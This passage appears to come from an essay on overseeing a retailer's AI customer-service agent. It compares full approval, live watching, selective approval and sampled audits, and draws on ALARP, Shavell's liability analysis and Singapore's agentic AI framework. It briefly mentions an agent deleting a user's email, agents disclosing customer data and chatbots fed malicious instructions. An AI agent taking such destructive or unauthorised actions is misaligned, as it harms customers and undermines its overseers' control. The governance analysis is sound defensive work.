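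A company that calls supervision disproportionate is applying the legal idea of proportionality by analogy, and partly reversing it. Courts mostly use the test to protect people and businesses from excessive public power, whereas the company is weighing its own wage bill against harm that may fall on its customers.

### How much risk may remain?

In the 2026 Cambridge University Press article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act through the safety-regulation principle that people who create a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, so a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents is still required.

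ALARP divides risks into three bands, which Teichmann matches to the Act's categories. Prohibited practices pose intolerable risks. High-risk systems pose risks that are tolerable only once the provider has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Limited-risk and minimal-risk systems fall into the broadly acceptable band, where the burden of heavy regulation would outweigh its benefits. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act requires the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all precautions, to be acceptable.

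Teichmann also applies this reasoning to human oversight. An AI system that decides which emergency patients to treat first might need people who can intervene in real time, while periodic audits and an option to override might be enough for one that screens CVs. The CV example still includes an override, so it does not support relying on audits alone for a high-risk agent.

The Act does not use the term ALARP. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. Teichmann treats similar wording elsewhere in the Act as equivalent to ALARP, but a court might not. A provider that left out a feasible safeguard because of its price would therefore take a legal risk.

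Article 9 doesn't apply to the retailer's customer-service agent, but the retailer can voluntarily adopt ALARP, which is stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Teichmann adds that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as technology improves. If reliable software for checking refunds became cheap next year, a retailer that had reasonably done without it would need a new reason to keep doing without it.

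### The cost of four ways to review 10,000 conversations

The retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, counted here as four weeks. If an employee takes two minutes to approve each one, the work takes 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. At €30 an hour, it costs €10,000.

Suppose that 100 of the conversations contain a fault, that each fault causes a loss of €20, and that the employee catches 70. Approval then prevents €1,400 in losses but costs €10,000, so it would break even only if the average fault cost about €143. The assumed 70% is generous, since people caught 14% and 39% of planted or hidden errors in the experiments with current agents. At 39%, approval would prevent €780 in losses and break even at about €256 a fault.

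The retailer could instead have a supervisor watch the conversations live. The cost depends only on the hours watched, so 160 hours would cost €4,800. Even a supervisor who caught every fault would save only €2,000. If the agent also worked nights and weekends, watching it around the clock would take 672 hours and cost more than approving every conversation.

Selective approval is much cheaper. Software could hold the riskiest 5% of conversations for an employee to approve or reject, such as those with a refund close to the cap or a second refund on the same order. Reviewing these 500 conversations takes about 17 hours and costs €500. If they contain half of all faults and the employee catches 70% of those, the retailer avoids €700 in losses.

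Auditing 300 traces at six minutes each takes 30 hours and costs €900. The six minutes allow three to read the trace and three to compare it with the order and payment records.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Faults stopped before they take effect | Loss avoided that month | Break-even loss per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 10,000 | €10,000 | 70 | €1,400 | €143 |
| Watch live for 160 hours | €4,800 | 30 (assumed) | €600 | €160 |
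| Approve the riskiest 500 | €500 | 35 | €700 | €14 |
| Audit 300 afterwards | €900 | 0 | Depends on repairs | Depends on how long faults last |

The figure for selective approval depends on how well the software selects conversations. The employee has to stop 25 faults for the retailer to break even, so the 500 selected conversations must contain at least 36 of the 100 faults. If they contain only 20, the retailer loses money.

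The audit's value depends on why the faults occur. If all 100 come from one outdated sentence in the refund policy, the audit has an 88% chance of finding the problem, assuming the auditor recognises 70% of faults. Correcting the sentence then saves €2,000 for each month the faults would otherwise have continued. If the 100 faults are unrelated slips, the retailer can use the audit to estimate their number, but no single correction would remove them. An approver would probably notice the outdated sentence sooner than an auditor, but once the retailer had corrected it, approving every conversation would prevent very little.

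A retailer that already approves the riskiest 500 refunds would pay another €9,500 to approve the rest, and would stop another 35 faults worth €700 in total. ALARP does not set a fixed ratio, but a cost more than 13 times the benefit is probably grossly disproportionate when the harm is a correctable €20 error. The calculation leaves out the correct refunds that an approver would wrongly block and the time customers would spend waiting.

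### A small chance of a very large loss

Now suppose that each conversation also has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing €1 million in harm, for example because the agent discloses the entire customer database. Across 10,000 conversations, the expected loss is

10,000 × (1/100,000) × €1,000,000 = €100,000 a month.

If approvers stopped 70% of these disasters, they would save €70,000 a month on average, seven times their cost. They would break even by catching just under 10% of all errors, large and small. Even the testers who refused only 14% of dangerous commands would have saved more than they cost.

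The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster is one in a million per conversation, the expected loss is €10,000 a month. Approval then prevents about €8,400 in monthly losses, including those from small faults, which is less than it costs. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 conversations without a disaster, which would take two and a half years. By then it would probably have replaced the agent's model several times.

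The retailer therefore has to estimate the risk from what the agent can do. An agent that can open only the current customer's records cannot disclose the whole database, and setting that limit probably costs less than a month of approvals. A possible €1 million loss is a good reason for a preventive safeguard, but human approval is necessary only where software cannot provide one.

Real-time approval can be disproportionate for one of an agent's tasks and plainly justified for another. Suppose the agent drafts a message telling 50,000 customers that a kettle is unsafe. Software can't easily determine whether the warning is correct, and a false one would be expensive and hard to take back. Having an employee spend half an hour checking the message before it is sent costs €15.

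### Payment after harm or rules before it

Economists have studied a similar choice in law, between holding people liable for the harm they cause and imposing safety rules before any harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which is better. Liability works well if the people who create a risk understand it better than the authorities, can pay for the harm, and are likely to face a claim. The fourth factor is administrative cost, which often favours liability because nobody has to bring a case unless harm occurs.

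Shavell compared kinds of law, not ways for a company to supervise software, but an audit resembles liability because in both cases people deal with harm after it happens. Approval resembles a safety rule.

The retailer knows more than any authority about its orders, its refund policy and the tricks its customers try. But this advantage is smaller with AI agents than with ordinary equipment. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what these systems will do. The vendor may also know about weaknesses in the model that the retailer does not.

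The retailer can easily pay for a €20 error but may be unable to pay for €1 million in harm. A company that would go bankrupt at €300,000 has little financial reason to guard against losses beyond that. Insurance would help the victims, but it would give the company less reason to be careful unless the insurer checked its precautions.

The likelihood of a claim is the weakest point for a customer-service agent, because few people sue over €18 and many never learn that the agent made a mistake. If the 100 monthly faults are all wrongly refused refunds and one customer in ten claims, the retailer pays €200 for €2,000 of harm. The retailer would then see a €900 audit as a waste of money, even in months when it saved customers €2,000. Retrospective oversight of small harms therefore requires the retailer to commit to looking for affected customers and paying them without waiting for complaints.

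Acting afterwards costs less to administer, because with prior approval the retailer pays for a check in every conversation, including the 99% without a fault. According to the Institute for Law & AI, liability can also work even when people disagree about how dangerous a technology is, whereas prior approval requires someone to decide beforehand which risks are acceptable.

Shavell concluded that liability works for typical accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. In a second paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither liability nor regulation is generally sufficient alone, because regulators lack perfect information and people who cause harm may escape a claim or be unable to pay. Using both is usually better. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to use preset limits to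 prevent the largest losses and audits to correct smaller ones.

The AI Act's categories don't necessarily match Shavell's conditions. Sarel examined the EU's earlier proposals, using ChatGPT as a test case, and found that their risk-based approach did not fit well with distinctions that matter in law and economics, such as known versus unknown risks. A retailer can't infer from the limited-risk label that its customers will claim for their losses or that it could afford to pay them.

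### Objections to relying on audits

Scale alone does not change the comparison between the cost of approval and the losses it prevents, because both rise in proportion. At 100 faults a month, the retailer's agent causes €24,000 in losses a year. Across 1,000 similar retailers, the losses would be €24 million a year, and approval would cost €120 million to prevent €16.8 million of them. The comparison is not enough, however, if the same people bear the losses repeatedly. A fault that affects only customers who write in Turkish may cause small losses on average and still be unfair, and the retailer should correct it even if doing so costs more than it saves. The comparison also fails if many retailers use the same model and attackers find one trick that works on all of them.

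A second difficulty is that the retailer keeps the savings while customers may bear the losses. Auditing 300 traces instead of approving every conversation saves the retailer €9,100 a month. It could repay all 100 customers and still have €7,100 left, but customers benefit only if it does repay them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes compensation schemes that would quickly pay people harmed by AI agents, without establishing who was at fault. The retailer could similarly pay any claim of up to €20 unless its records contradict the claim. It would pay some dishonest claims, but a limit per customer would contain those losses. Repayment would resolve the difficulty when customers lose money, but it would not make up for a disclosed address in the same way.

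Deployers also judge their own risk and have a reason to underestimate it. In the retailer's calculation, changing one guess from one in 100,000 to one in a million makes approval look too expensive. An outside authority would not necessarily guess better, because it knows less about the business. The retailer can make its judgment easier to challenge by writing down its assumptions before it deploys the agent and having someone outside the project review them. That person should also choose the random sample of traces. These steps don't fully remove the conflict of interest, so the objection remains strong where a wrong guess could seriously harm people who had no say in the decision.

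A named overseer may take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, mention the same danger for doctors and patients when an opaque medical system fails. The problem is probably worse for an approver, whose name is on all 10,000 decisions, than for an auditor. But a manager could also blame the auditor for a fault in one of the 9,700 conversations the audit plan left unread. Whoever set the sample size should answer for what the sample missed, and the auditor should answer only for the traces they read. The auditor also needs enough time to read those traces and the authority to suspend the agent.

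Both kinds of review also intrude on privacy. An approver sees every customer's messages and an auditor sees only 3% of them, but an audit requires the retailer to keep logs that it might otherwise delete and that a thief could steal. The retailer can reduce both problems by replacing names with codes and deleting each log after a fixed period that leaves time for review and complaints. Reviewers lose some privacy too, because detecting careless approval can involve recording how quickly they respond and how often they overrule the agent. An audit needs less of this monitoring because there are fewer decisions to time, although planted errors still test the auditor.

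### Singapore's guidance and other approaches

Singapore has some of the most detailed official advice on this choice. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for companies in January 2026 and revised it in May. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It also warns that agents may act too fast for people to stop them, and that asking people for constant approval can lead to automation bias and alert fatigue.

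The framework assesses risk by how much harm an error could do and how likely an error is. The harm depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data, its ability to change records, and whether someone can reverse the changes. The likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, and its exposure to untrusted information. If the retailer raised the refund cap to €5,000, the agent's risk under this framework would rise, but its class under the AI Act would not change.

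IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person approves every action at the first level, significant steps at the second, and only critical steps at the third, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks Unique to Agentic AI* (2026), gives deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples. Requiring approval for every message and every €18 refund would bring back the €10,000 bill. The retailer can avoid that with a threshold like the one at IMDA's third level, requiring approval only for payments above a certain amount.

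The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was feasible:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are in the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly.
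- About 30%, such as failed connections between systems, are in the middle tier. The agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are in the highest tier, and the agent does not touch them.

The lowest tier depends only partly on audits, because the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal before the agent closes the ticket. This check catches misunderstandings but would not stop an impostor who asked for someone else's password. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, but an intruder could copy files before the next audit, and revoking access would not retrieve the copies. The case study reports that the company saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can run such a system but not that the system is safe.

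Dayos's third question, about the feasibility of human review, also needs care because feasibility affects what supervision costs, not how dangerous an action is. If an action could do serious damage and nobody can review it in time, the company should limit or withdraw the agent's power to take it. Dayos appears to follow this approach in its highest tier.

Singapore's IMDA gives stricter advice for less mature software. It recommends that organisations avoid leaving OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, unsupervised for long periods. It also advises them to enforce approval requirements through system controls rather than prompts where possible.

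Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise match oversight to risk in their academic framework. They recommend that people take part in individual decisions when risk is medium or high, and supervise the system ("on the loop") when risk is low. In one of their low-risk examples, an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes cases it can't handle to a person. They expect people to monitor the system and respond to anomalies, which is more than a weekly audit provides. Their framework and Singapore's both support lighter supervision of low-risk agents, but neither includes a test of whether it leads to fewer or less serious errors.

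### When an audit is enough

An audit can be the main form of human oversight for an agent, or for one of its tasks, if all of these conditions hold:

- Nobody is likely to suffer serious or lasting harm from a single error, and the organisation can repair the usual errors.
- Software limits the total loss between audits. With a daily refund limit of €2,000 and a weekly audit, the retailer can pay out at most €14,000 before someone looks.
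- The log is complete enough to reconstruct a case, and the agent cannot alter it.
- Someone reads a random sample often enough, with the time and knowledge to recognise faults and the authority to suspend the agent.
- The organisation looks for other people affected by each fault and compensates them without waiting for a claim.
- Customers can reach an employee who can change the result.
- No law requires a person to take part in the decision or to be able to intervene while the agent is working.

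If a condition fails for only one task, the organisation can supervise that task more closely and rely on the audit for the rest. The retailer's refunds probably meet the conditions once its payment software enforces the limits, but replies to customers in distress do not.

The retailer should also decide in advance which events will bring back closer supervision, because a manager who decides after a bad week may be tempted to wait for another week's figures.

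| Event | Immediate response | When to return to audits |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model, or the retailer gives the agent a new tool | Approve the first 200 affected conversations | The tests pass and the approvers find no serious fault |
| The audit finds eight or more faults in 300 traces, when three are usual | Approve the type of request involved | The retailer has corrected the cause, and a new sample is back to normal |
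| The agent discloses one customer's data to another | Suspend access to customer records | Software blocks the route that the data took |
| Many customers send nearly identical complaints | Hold the refunds for an employee | The retailer has blocked the trick |
| The payment provider lists refunds that are missing from the log | Stop automatic refunds | The two records agree again |
| Nobody has read any traces for two weeks | Lower the refund cap to €10 | Someone has completed the missed audits |

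The threshold is eight faults because, if the true rate is still 1%, a sample of 300 will contain eight or more by chance only about 1% of the time. A single disclosure of personal data should trigger a response without any such calculation.

The retailer should reassess the whole arrangement, rather than add a temporary check, if it raises the cap, starts serving children or uses the agent for a new purpose such as recruitment. It should do the same after a successful attack. Teichmann notes that a chatbot that normally needs only a transparency notice can become dangerous if someone feeds it malicious instructions.

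Closer supervision should be narrow and have an end date. Approving 200 conversations after a model change takes less than seven hours and costs €200, and the employee knows what has changed and why the check matters. If the retailer never ends the check, the cost will rise back towards €10,000 a month.
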